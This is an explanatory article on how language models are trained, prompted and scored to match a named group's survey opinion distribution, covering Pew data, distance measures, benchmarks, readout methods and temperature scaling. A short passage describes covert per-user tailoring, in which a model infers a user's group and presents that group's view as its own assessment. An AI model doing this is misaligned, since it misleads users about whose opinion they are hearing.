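# Training methods for matching a named group's opinion distribution

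## What it means to match a group's opinions

A language model matches a group's opinions when it gives each possible answer to a question as often as the group's members do. Members of a group seldom all agree, so the target is the share of members who choose each answer, which surveys estimate. Researchers can bring a model's answers closer to these shares by naming the group in the model's instructions, supplying examples of the group's answers, or training the model further on survey data. Social scientists hope to use such models to test questionnaires and study public opinion. The same methods could also affect what a chatbot tells its users.

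In October 2025 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 5,111 adults whether their country was gaining ground, losing ground or staying in about the same place in scientific achievements, compared with other countries. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, reported these percentages, counting people who lean towards a party as members of it:

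| | Gaining ground | About the same | Losing ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19 | 49 | 32 |
| Democrats | 9 | 25 | 65 |
| All US adults | 13 | 38 | 47 |

To match Republicans, a model that received this question 100 times would have to answer "losing ground" about 32 times, "about the same" 49 times and "gaining ground" 19 times. To match Democrats, it would have to answer "losing ground" about 65 times. A model that answered "losing ground" every time would match Democrats badly, even though that was their most common answer, because about a third of them chose something else.

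### Where a model's answer shares come from

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. To write, it draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose the prompt contains the Pew question with its answers labelled A, B and C, and ends with "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to each letter. Those three probabilities, rescaled to add up to one, are one version of the model's opinion distribution.

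The probabilities a model gives to different answers depend on how developers trained it. A base model has learned only to continue text from a very large collection of writing. Training penalises it for giving a low probability to the word that came next. If a share p(y) of writers follow some text with the answer y, and the model gives that answer the probability q(y), the average penalty is −Σ p(y) log q(y), which is smallest when q(y) equals p(y) for every answer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, take this as a reason to expect base models to copy the spread of opinion among the people who wrote the text. Those people are internet users, though, and were not sampled to represent a country's population.

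Nearly every chatbot that the public uses is a post-trained model, which is a base model that developers have trained further on examples of good replies and, in many cases, on ratings. In training on ratings, people compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce replies with high predicted ratings. This procedure doesn't reward a model for giving answers in proportion to their support. If raters slightly prefer one answer to a contested question, a model can earn the best average rating by giving that answer every time. Developers usually limit how far the model may drift from its starting point, which softens the effect.

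### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can handle disagreement, which they call forms of pluralism, and matching shares is one of them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, organises the literature around the same three. The Pew question can illustrate all of them.

A model with Overton pluralism presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked whether American science is gaining ground, holding steady or losing ground, the model would make the case for each answer in one reply. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population agree with it. Someone has to decide which answers qualify,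 and poor decisions produce false balance.

Steerable pluralism is the ability to adopt a stated perspective faithfully. For example, a model asked to answer as a Republican gives a reply that a Republican could recognise. The perspective need not belong to a group of people. Wu and Bodhwani ask a model whether a city should expand its car-free streets, and tell it to put access for people with limited mobility first. The reply passes their test if it follows from that priority, not merely if it changes when the instruction changes.

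Under distributional pluralism, the model's probability of giving each answer y to a question x should be close to the share of the reference group g that gives it: P_model(y | x, g) ≈ P_human(y | x, g). For all US adults that means 13, 38 and 47 percent. Such a model would give a popular but harmful answer as often as the group does, which Sorensen and colleagues list among the limits of the idea. They also doubt that one model can satisfy every definition of pluralism at once. For example, a model that covers three views in every reply cannot also pick just one of them 47 percent of the time.

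Matching a named group combines the last two. The group's name is the condition, as in steerable pluralism, and the model is judged against the group's answer shares. The shares are needed because "answer as a Republican" has no single right response when Republicans split 19%, 49% and 32% across three answers. Without them, a model could satisfy a casual reader by giving the stereotypical answer each time.

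### Whose opinions

A claim that a model matches public opinion is incomplete unless it specifies which public. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish a whole population, a country or region that the researcher singles out for comparison, and a subgroup defined by traits such as age or party. One survey can supply several of these targets, and they may differ widely. In Pew Research Center's *More Americans now support than oppose all-day school cellphone bans* (2026), 48 percent of US adults backed a ban on phones throughout the school day, compared with 28 percent of those under 30 and 57 percent of those 65 and over. A model that matched the national figure exactly would overstate young adults' support by 20 points.

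The arithmetic of averages can also hide much worse errors. When groups don't overlap and together make up the whole population, the population's share for an answer is the weighted average of the groups' shares:

P(y | x) = Σ w_g P(y | x, g)

where w_g is the fraction of people in group g. Many different sets of group shares produce the same average. Wu and Bodhwani give a made-up case with two groups of equal size, in which 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other prefer option A. A model that reverses the two figures still comes out at 50 percent overall, a perfect match, while it misplaces 60 percent of the answers in each group. Much the same would happen if a model swapped the Republican and Democratic rows on American science. Its national figure for "losing ground" would hardly move.

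Choosing smaller groups doesn't solve this problem, because each split leaves fewer respondents. A survey that includes enough women to estimate their opinions well may include only a few dozen women over 65 of one religion, and a model can match or miss the figure for that smaller group by chance. Wu and Bodhwani add that a faithful model must also preserve agreement between groups, because a model that makes two groups differ on a question they answer alike has invented a stereotype.

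A claim that a model matches a group's opinions should also include a date. Kennedy and Kikuchi report that in October 2023, 44 percent of Republicans and 37 percent of Democrats thought the country was losing ground in science. Two years later, 32 percent of Republicans and 65 percent of Democrats thought so. A model that had learned the 2023 pattern perfectly would now get the direction of the party gap wrong.

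Choosing the population is even harder for a general-purpose assistant. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose distribution ChatGPT should match but don't answer the question. A researcher who wants to know what Democrats think doesn't have this problem, because the research question names the group.

### What models matched by default

An unsteered model still has an opinion distribution, which has to resemble some people's opinions more than others'. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made the first large attempt to find out whose in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys, and put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared each model's answer probabilities with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

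Each of the 60 groups was closer in its opinions to the overall population than any of the models was. Most of the models differed from the average American about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

The base models all leaned towards people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback leaned towards liberal, well-educated, high-income and less religious people. On income, for instance, OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.801 against people earning under $30,000 and 0.777 against those earning $100,000 or more. The feedback-trained text-davinci-003 reversed the order, scoring 0.692 and 0.708.

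The later model, text-davinci-003, matched every ideological and income group in the comparison less closely than davinci had, and the drop was smallest for liberals. The match with liberals fell from 0.774 to 0.721, while the match with very conservative people fell from 0.772 to 0.661. These scores don't support the common claim that post-training moved models towards liberals.

Part of the reason is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option. It gave over 99 percent to approval of Joe Biden, though no large group of Americans is that unanimous. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers came close to the most common answers of liberals and moderates but left out the dissent within those groups. Sorensen and colleagues have since found this loss of variety after post-training in newer models. In every pair they tested, the base model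 came closer to national survey answers than its post-trained version did.

The reason the lean changed direction is less certain. The groups that the newer models matched best resembled the workers whose ratings OpenAI had used for an earlier model, who were mostly young and college-educated, with hardly anyone over 65. Santurkar and colleagues note the resemblance but decline to call it the cause, because OpenAI had not published the data behind its commercial models. AI21's feedback-trained model kept the leanings of the base models, so post-training doesn't have to produce the shift. The shift also varied by topic, and on religion even text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives. Every model matched some groups poorly, including people over 65, the widowed and frequent churchgoers.

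All nine models are out of date, and their scores are no guide to a current chatbot, but the reasons for wanting a training method have held up better. A single default distribution cannot match two groups that disagree. Republicans and Democrats are 33 points apart on "losing ground", so whatever share a model gives that answer, it will be off by at least 16 points for one of them. At least in 2023, naming the group in the prompt improved the match only modestly, and the poorly matched groups still lagged behind.

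### Reporting, speaking as a member, and answering the user

Most of the people who build these methods have research uses in mind. A survey designer can test a draft questionnaire on a model that stands in for several groups, and find confusing items before paying respondents. A model could also forecast how a group would answer a question that no pollster has asked it yet, although only a later poll can show whether the forecast was accurate. Sorensen and colleagues also suggest using models to simulate whole populations of interacting characters and to study the internet as a record of culture. They see steerable models as useful in writing and deliberation, where people may want to hear views they do not hold.

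None of these uses requires a model to adopt a group's view when it answers a user's own question. Three acts are easy to confuse here because a model can write "the US is losing ground" in each of them.

A model may report what a group thinks. For example, if a user asks how Democrats see American science, the model might reply that roughly two-thirds of them believe the country is losing ground. This is a factual claim that anyone can check against the poll. Researchers can also obtain a whole distribution this way, by asking the model what share of the group would give each answer. This method is called estimation.

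A model may speak as a member of the group on request. For example, when a user asks it to answer as a Democrat would, it may reply in the first person that the country is losing ground. The user knows this is a role because they assigned it. Emulation means repeating such a request many times and counting the answers. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that the models they tested were more accurate when they described what share of a group gives each answer than when they simulated the answers. A good score for reporting is therefore weak evidence that a model can simulate the group's members.

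A model may also give the group's view as its own answer. For example, a user asks whether the United States is losing ground in science without naming a group, and the model gives the reply typical of Democrats as if it were its own assessment of the facts, without labeling it as one group's opinion. If the model chose that group because it inferred that the user was a Democrat, and the user never learns this, this is covert per-user tailoring.

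Researchers do not consistently use separate terms for these acts. Wu and Bodhwani use "steerable pluralism" to mean following an explicit condition. They treat personalisation to an individual as a related but separate subject, because predicting one user's preferences does not show that a system represents disagreement among people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) goes further and defines the term as "conditioning on explicit user attributes". Under that definition, the group label describes the person asking, whereas in a request to answer as a Democrat it describes a perspective that anyone might want to hear, whatever their own party.

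## How a match is scored, and the benchmarks that do it

Researchers score a match by comparing the survey's answer shares with the model's and reducing the difference to one number. Several formulas do this, and they rank errors differently.

Total variation distance is the simplest. If p_i is the share of the group that chose answer i, and q_i is the model's share for the same answer, then:

TV = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

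Total variation distance is the fraction of answers that would have to move to another option for the predicted distribution to match the group's. Suppose 40 percent of a group strongly agree with a statement, 30 percent agree, 20 percent disagree and 10 percent strongly disagree. One model predicts 30/40/20/10 and another predicts 30/30/20/20. Both score 0.1 because 10 percent of the answers would have to move in each case, even though the first model only changed some strong agreement to mild agreement and the second changed it to strong disagreement.

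Wasserstein distance, also known as earth mover's distance, counts how far the misplaced answers have to travel along the scale. When the answers have an order, the formula compares running totals:

W = Σ |F_p(i) − F_q(i)|

Here F_p(i) is the share of the group that chose answer i or any answer before it, and F_q(i) is the same share for the model. The group's running totals are 40, 70, 90 and 100 percent. The first model's are 30, 70, 90 and 100 percent. Only the first total differs from the group's, by 10 points, so the distance is 0.1 steps. The second model's are 30, 60, 80 and 100 percent. The first three totals each differ from the group's by 10 points, so the distance is 0.3 steps. This measure is not meaningful for a question whose answers have no order, such as which of five news sources a person trusts most.

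Jensen-Shannon distance compares both sets of shares with their midpoint, m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2:

JS = √( ½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i/m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i/m_i) )

It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores the order of the answers. Many papers report the quantity under the root, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is a smaller number for the same error. The measure reacts strongly when a model wipes out an answer that some people give. A third prediction, 45/33/22/0, shows this:

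| Prediction for a 40/30/20/10 group | Total variation | Wasserstein, in steps | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30/40/20/10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 30/30/20/20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 45/33/22/0 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

These three models get the same score on total variation. The second scores worst on Wasserstein distance, and the third scores worst on Jensen-Shannon distance.

Scores differ in whether a higher number means a better match and in what they compare. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, reports both the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which falls as a match improves, and a representativeness score, which rises. Researchers also use the divergence to compare a model's answers across repeated runs. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), models that answered a security survey gave each answer in almost the same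 proportion on every run, but those proportions still differed from the human ones.

Wasserstein scores are especially hard to compare between papers because some researchers divide them by the longest possible move, which is three steps on a four-point scale, so that every question runs from 0 to 1. The 0.3 steps above then become 0.1. Santurkar and colleagues did this and then subtracted the result from 1, so higher scores were better in their study. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another study that used a normalised version to compare ideological groups.

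In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) print the formula without any division, but their scores suggest that they divided anyway. A Wasserstein distance in whole steps can't be smaller than the total variation, because every misplaced answer moves at least one step. They report a distance of only 0.178 for a guess that gives every answer an equal share. The same kind of guess had a total variation of 0.363 in the benchmark by Meister and colleagues, which draws partly on the same questions. *Posterior Twins* (2026), a test of systems that simulate people for business decisions, reports distances as high as 4.19, which would be impossible on a four-point scale.

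### What counts as a good score

A distance of 0.2 means little without the distance for a guess made with no information about the group. The usual comparison is the uniform guess, which gives every answer the same share. Meister and colleagues also report a distance of about 0.71 for a guess that puts everyone on the group's most common answer. That number is hard to believe because the distance for such a guess is exactly the share of people who chose another answer. The most common answer would therefore have attracted only 29 percent of a group on average, in a benchmark where many questions have four or five options.

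Even a good model shouldn't be expected to score a perfect 0, because a survey is only a sample. To measure how much the human answers vary by chance, Suh and colleagues randomly drew respondents from each group, with replacement, until they had as many as in the original group. They measured the distance between the new answer shares and the original ones, and repeated this 1,000 times. On OpinionQA, the average distance was 0.031. A model that scored 0.10 on the same questions would have closed a little over half the gap between the uniform guess (0.178) and this noise level.

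A third comparison is with people's guesses about each other. Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to estimate how groups such as Democrats or Republicans had answered the same questions they gave the models, collecting four estimates per question. The workers' average total variation was 0.250. The best model of 2024, GPT-4, reached 0.204 when it stated percentages, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than the workers. The researchers left out questions about other countries because the workers couldn't be expected to know those countries well.

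Meister and colleagues call the result "not particularly promising", even though the models beat people, because earlier research had shown that people are poor at predicting what the other party thinks. No social scientist would replace a survey of Republicans with a survey that asks others what Republicans think, and the models were only slightly better than that.

For a named group, the national result is a tougher baseline than a uniform guess. Across 167 questions from recent opinion surveys, Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, found that national shares were on average only 0.072 in total variation from the shares of groups within the country. A model could ignore the group's name, report the national result and still look accurate, so it has to beat that baseline to show that it captures anything specific to the group.

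### What the benchmarks contain

OpinionQA, the set of Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues built, is still the most common starting point, but papers that report an OpinionQA score often use only part of it. Suh and colleagues tested models on 22 groups, using about 500 questions that Santurkar and colleagues picked because groups disagreed on them. Meister and colleagues drew 100 questions from the same contentious set and tested models on six groups: Democrats, Republicans, men, women, and Black and white Americans. Scores from the full set and these subsets aren't comparable.

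GlobalOpinionQA replaces demographic groups with countries and takes its answer shares from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes Survey. Meister and colleagues used 100 of its questions, which they selected for disagreement between countries. The benchmark tests whether a model can tell one national public from another, but it can't test whether the model understands disagreements within a country.

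Meister and colleagues built NYT Book Opinions to test whether steering works outside politics and culture. It covers 235 books that the *New York Times* had judged the best of the past two decades. Each of 346 people read summaries of 26 books and rated on a four-point scale how likely they were to read each one. Republicans gave higher ratings than Democrats to *Washington's Crossing*, a history of the American Revolutionary War, while Democrats gave higher ratings to Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*.

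Steering a model, by telling it which group to answer for or showing it some of the group's other answers, reduced its error less on the books than on OpinionQA. The same was true of the human guessers. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because a book preference reveals a person's values only indirectly. Small samples may also contribute, since each book had only about 38 ratings, and fewer once the researchers split them by party. They calculate that 30 random draws from a known distribution miss it by 0.115 on average. Noise of that size in the target could hide part of the benefit of steering.

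SubPOP-Eval tests whether a method still works when the pollster changes. Suh and colleagues made it from 133 questions in the 2022 General Social Survey, run by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. It covers the same 22 groups as their version of OpinionQA. NORC and Pew recruit people and word questions differently, so a model that has only learned patterns specific to Pew's surveys should do worse here. The reference points also differ from OpinionQA's, at 0.208 for a uniform guess and 0.033 for resampled respondents.

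*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest benchmark and puts 20 datasets into one multiple-choice format. Besides opinion surveys, these include moral dilemmas, gambles, personality tests and factual questions that people often get wrong. The participants come from more than 130 countries. One part of the benchmark has 7,167 questions about broad populations, such as US workers on a crowdsourcing site. The other has 6,343 cases, drawn from five large surveys, about groups that share one trait, such as an age band or a religion.

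SimBench builds the uniform guess into the score:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

P is the human distribution, Q is the model's and U is the uniform guess. A perfect match scores 100, a uniform guess scores 0, and anything worse than a uniform guess scores below 0. In the example above, a uniform guess has a total variation of 0.2 from the 40/30/20/10 group, so all three predictions score 50. If the group had split 85/5/5/5, the same error of 0.1 would score 83. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the uniform guess's average total variation across the whole dataset, because the formula would divide by zero for an evenly split group.

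Hu and colleagues tested 45 models, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below 0, which is worse than assuming that every answer is equally common. Models did best on ordinary survey questions, with the top ones reaching about 60 on OpinionQA. But even the best models often scored below 0 on conspiracy beliefs, manipulative attitudes and how funny people find jokes. Hu and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models reluctant to imitate views like these.

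Naming a specific group lowered the scores of the five models in this comparison by 1.3 to 4.6 points, relative to their scores for the general population on the same questions. The average loss was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are, 5.0 for political groups and 1.2 for men and women. The researchers chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so the loss would probably be smaller on an ordinary questionnaire.

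### Scores of current models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so SimBench's published scores are a poor guide to what models can do now. Imam gives newer figures for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. On 400 randomly chosen results from European opinion surveys, each consisting of one group's answers to one question, their average total variation was between 0.061 and 0.062. On 1,000 results from questions with new wording, the two models' best runs scored 0.037 and 0.033.

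These numbers are far better than GPT-4's 0.204, but the difference doesn't measure how much models have improved since 2024 because the tasks were different. Imam gave the models the national answer to each question and asked them to adjust it for the group, while Meister and colleagues provided no national answer.

Imam's direction test is more informative. It scores whether the model moved in the right direction from the national figure, counting only group differences too large to attribute to sampling noise. The two Claude models scored between 79 and 83 percent on 382 such differences, with half credit for repeating the national figure. A simple statistical model that used each group's typical past deviation scored 77 percent. Current models can therefore predict something about how groups differ, but on this test they did only slightly better than the simple model. Imam founded the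 company that sells the rival model in the study and has not released its training data, so nobody else can fully reproduce the comparison.

The best model also depends on the measure. In *Posterior Twins*, Claude Opus 4.7 picked the most common human answer in 77 percent of 226 cases, more often than any other general-purpose model tested, but GPT-5.4 had the lowest Wasserstein distance among those models. A specialised system, TL-Twin Alpha, had the lowest distance overall, though it picked the most common answer only 70.5 percent of the time. The distance is more useful to someone who wants to know how a group divides.

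### What an average hides

Most papers average the distance over questions and groups, which can hide large errors. Pooling the groups' answers before scoring can also hide them. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a model swaps two groups' answers, so the total variation is 0 for the whole population but 0.6 for each group. Averaging the two group scores would expose this mistake.

A low score can also hide a missing minority. The 45/33/22/0 prediction above misses by only 0.1, the same as a model that confuses "agree" with "strongly agree", but it predicts that nobody strongly disagrees. For a researcher studying whether a policy has committed opponents, that is the worst of the three errors. Benchmarks could detect it by reporting how often a model gives almost no probability to an answer that a meaningful share of the group chose.

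Averages also mix questions on which people agree with questions that divide them. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and the base models did better on the most divided questions. An overall score can therefore rise while a model gets worse on the questions that matter most for representing disagreement.

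Another common mistake is for a model to get the average answer right but the spread wrong. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) looked for this in simulated psychology experiments using Cohen's d, the difference between two conditions' average answers divided by the spread of answers within them. If simulated people answer too much alike, the spread is too small and d is too large. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large. Across 25 effects from eight studies, frontier models missed the human d by 1.25 to 3.90 on average, compared with 0.22 for the model Ye and colleagues had trained for the purpose. These were experiments rather than surveys of named groups, but a model that understates the spread in one setting may well do so in the other.

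### Errors in the surveys

The human shares in a benchmark are estimates too. For a simple random sample of n people, the usual margin of error for a share p is about 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n). A share of 30 percent has a margin of about 3 points with 1,000 respondents and 9 points with 100. Pollsters also give more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) defines the target share as the total weight of the respondents who chose an answer, divided by the total weight of everyone in the group who answered. Uneven weights make the margin of error larger than the formula gives for the same number of respondents.

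In the resampling test by Suh and colleagues, the chance variation was 0.012 for white Americans, who made up 66 percent of the respondents in one of the Pew surveys, and 0.089 for Muslims, who made up 0.7 percent. A model that scored 0.10 for both groups would be clearly wrong about white Americans, but about as close to Muslims' answers as a fresh sample of the same size. Hu and colleagues require at least 300 respondents for a named group. They don't test combinations of traits, such as young Black men, because too few people remain, although these are the groups for which researchers would most like a substitute for a survey.

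Surveys also go out of date. Most benchmarks record opinions at one moment, so a model that has learned what people think now scores worse. Regular new surveys would help, but models would still need to be compared with a fair baseline. Imam tested one on 2,145 European results collected after the release of the model that Imam had adapted, most of them for questions repeated from earlier surveys. The baseline added the group's gap from the national figure in the previous survey to the new national figure. It did almost as well as the best models, scoring 0.041 in total variation, compared with 0.037 to 0.039 for the frontier models and 0.046 for Imam's own.

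A model may also have read the results of old surveys during training. Hu and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain much, because most of their data is in specialised statistical files and even the best score on OpinionQA is far from 100. The first argument is weaker for Pew's surveys, because Pew publishes many of its results by party and age in ordinary web articles, the sort of text that models learn from.

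All of this scoring depends on multiple-choice questions, which limit what it can prove. People adjust their answers to the wording of a question and to what seems respectable, and a fixed list of answers excludes any opinion its designer didn't think of. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) tests models on the game show *Family Feud*, in which people answer in their own words. In one example, 49 of 100 respondents said magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards. The paper calls this task much harder than OpinionQA, where a model chooses from at most five options, because the model has to produce the answers as well as estimate their shares.

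Meister and colleagues note that models can express different opinions in open-ended text from those they choose from a list of answers. The researchers still used lists because models refuse to write at length on some controversial topics and no reliable method exists for grading the opinions in long replies. A good benchmark score is therefore evidence of how a model answers a questionnaire, but only weak evidence of what it would write in a conversation.

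## How the model's opinion distribution is read out

To score a match, researchers need the model's answer shares, and how they obtain them can affect the score more than which model they use. In the 2024 benchmark by Meister and colleagues, GPT-4's average total variation was 0.229 with one readout method and 0.550 with another, for the same groups and questions.

### Four readout methods

The first-token method takes the model's opinion distribution from the probability it gives each answer letter as the next token (a word or piece of a word). Some probability goes to tokens that aren't valid answers, so the researcher discards those and rescales the remaining probabilities to total 100 percent. If the valid answers A, B and C have probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, their shares become 67, 22 and 11 percent.

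Reading out the model's token probabilities takes one run per question, but it requires access to those probabilities. Anthropic didn't provide them when Meister and colleagues tested its models. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Survey Response Generation* that OpenAI returns only the 20 most probable tokens. They also warn that the most probable first token may not match the answer the model goes on to write, because a reply can begin with words such as "My answer is". Longer answers can take many more runs. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that a single distribution over 300 three-letter airport codes would take 300 to 900.

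A second method is to have the model answer the question many times and count the answers. If each answer comes from a separate call, each answer's share of the total approaches the model's own token probability for it as the number of calls grows. Meister and colleagues instead asked for a sequence of 30 answers in one reply, such as ABBBAABD... Each new answer can then depend on the earlier ones, because they are already in the model's context. With only 30 answers, chance also adds some error.

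The third method, which involves no sampling, is to ask the model to estimate the percentage for each option. The model receives the question and its options and replies with a list such as A 25%, B 20%, C 45%, D 10%.

In the fourth method, the model answers in its own words without seeing the options. A second model, called the judge, then assigns each reply to one of the survey's answers, and the researcher counts the replies to find each answer's share. This method comes closest to interviewing people, but the judge's mistakes affect the shares.

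### The coin test

Meister and colleagues used a biased coin to check whether these methods can recover a distribution the model already has. They gave GPT-4 the odds in the prompt and asked it to simulate a flip. If heads has a 70 percent chance, the token for heads should have a probability of 0.7, but GPT-4's token probabilities were far from the stated odds. Its results were much closer when it generated a sequence of 30 flips or stated a percentage. A poor token-probability score on a survey is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks information about a group.

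In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time. It chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. They also asked for an even split between the first and last of five options. The model avoided the middle three as instructed but chose the first in every call.

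GPT-4o could describe the same distributions almost perfectly, with an average total variation distance of 0.03. When it was asked for one draw at a time, none of the eight prompts brought the distance below 0.43, even though some told it to reason step by step or follow a sampling procedure. Such a procedure needs a random number to start from, and GPT-4o doesn't produce one. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 percent of calls.

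Post-training seems to cause much of this error. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo 2, a model whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. The base model missed the target distributions by 0.236 on average. The error rose to 0.321 after training on example replies, 0.411 after training on preferences and 0.442 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. By contrast, a Qwen base model trained on trillions of additional tokens, without any instruction training, did slightly better than the original Qwen model. These models were small, and even their base versions didn't sample reliably.

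### The 2024 ranking and the knowledge-to-simulation gap

On real survey questions, Meister and colleagues found the same order. The table gives each model's average total variation over three datasets, when the prompt either named the group or also gave examples of its answers:

| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not available |
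| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not available |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

All three models with available token probabilities did worse than a uniform guess, which scored 0.363. Earlier studies that relied on token probabilities, including the one by Santurkar and colleagues, probably underestimated what their models could report about groups.

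Meister and colleagues define the knowledge-to-simulation gap as the extra error from sampling, relative to the error of the stated percentages:

gap = TV(sequence) / TV(stated) − 1

For GPT-4 the gap is 0.278 / 0.229 − 1, or about 21 percent. Across the five models it ranged from 9 percent for GPT-3.5 to 44 percent for Claude 3 Opus. A small gap isn't necessarily a good sign. GPT-3.5 had the smallest because its stated percentages were the least accurate of the five, so it had less accuracy to lose when its answers were counted instead. Part of every gap is also sampling error from counting only 30 answers.

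Stated percentages were not the most accurate method in every test. When the prompt named no group, Claude 3 Haiku was more accurate on OpinionQA with a sequence than with percentages (0.372 against 0.427, where lower is better). On GlobalOpinionQA, the token probabilities of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 were slightly more accurate than the uniform guess.

These results are for models from 2023 and 2024, but later work on other models mostly agrees. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods in 32 million simulated answers to US and German political surveys, using ten versions of open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. They described one respondent at a time to the model and averaged the results within groups such as women or the residents of a state. Across all the surveys, stated percentages gave the best match for groups. For votes in the 2025 German election, total variation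 was about 0.30 lower with stated percentages than with first-token probabilities. For the 2016 US election, the difference was only 0.03, which could be due to chance. Letting the models reason before they answered didn't consistently help.

Jang and colleagues compared describing and sampling on 100 OpinionQA questions. When GPT-4o described the US public's opinions, its error against the survey was 0.22. When it answered as 100 people with different ages, races, incomes and parties, the error was 0.46, and copying the traits of actual Pew respondents didn't reduce it. Sampling had a higher error even on the 25 questions that the model described worst, at 0.49 against 0.34. In a separate check, the same simulated person answered each question 50 times and gave the same answer every time in 57 percent of cases.

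Stated percentages are better than token probabilities mainly because their spread is closer to that of human answers. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, measured spread on a scale from 0, where one answer gets everything, to 1, where all answers get equal shares. Across six models and three datasets, human answers averaged 0.75. Stated percentages were a little too even at 0.85, and token probabilities were much too concentrated at 0.32. In a test of three models on the World Values Survey, the two methods were about equally good at identifying a country's most common answer.

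Percentages that are too even can also produce misleading scores. Mongolia appeared to be Olmo 3.1 32B's second-best match among 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' survey answers are spread almost evenly, so an almost even guess scores well.

Liu and colleagues also found that the two readouts disagreed about the most likely answer on 37 percent of World Values Survey questions. They therefore mix the two distributions, with weights chosen so that the model's actual top answer usually stays on top. This raised agreement with that answer from 71.6 to 95.6 percent, but it also moved the distribution further from the human answers, increasing the average total variation distance from 0.288 to 0.338.

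Meister and colleagues suggest that anyone who needs individual answers ask the model for percentages and then draw from them with an ordinary random number generator. This solves the sampling problem for multiple-choice answers, but it doesn't produce answers in a simulated person's own words, which researchers testing a questionnaire often want to read.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the usual repair for token probabilities that are too concentrated. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

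q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and higher values flatten it. Suppose a model answering as a Democrat responds to the Pew question on American science with probabilities of 90 percent for "about the same", 9 percent for "losing ground" and 1 percent for "gaining ground". At a temperature of 2, these become roughly 70, 22 and 7 percent.

Temperature scaling hasn't changed the order of the answers, and it can't, because the larger of two probabilities stays larger when both are raised to the same positive power. In the Pew survey, 65 percent of Democrats chose "losing ground", but the model still gives "about the same" the highest probability. Raising the temperature further would bring all three answers closer to a third each, with "about the same" still the most likely. Temperature scaling can therefore correct a model that is too sure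 of the group's most common answer, but not one that prefers a different answer.

Meister and colleagues tested temperature scaling on their benchmark. It cut GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273 and GPT-3.5's from 0.455 to 0.296, but Llama 3's only from 0.495 to 0.469. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the temperature that brought the model closest to the true survey answers, separately for each dataset and steering method. Someone with a new question would have to use a temperature chosen on older questions, which might not fit the new one.

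Some distributions are too concentrated for raising the sampling temperature to be practical. On a few of the targets set by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o's top option was more than a million times as probable as the next. Turning that into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. A researcher who has the probabilities can apply any temperature afterwards, but one who can only collect answers cannot exceed that limit.

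### Option order and labels

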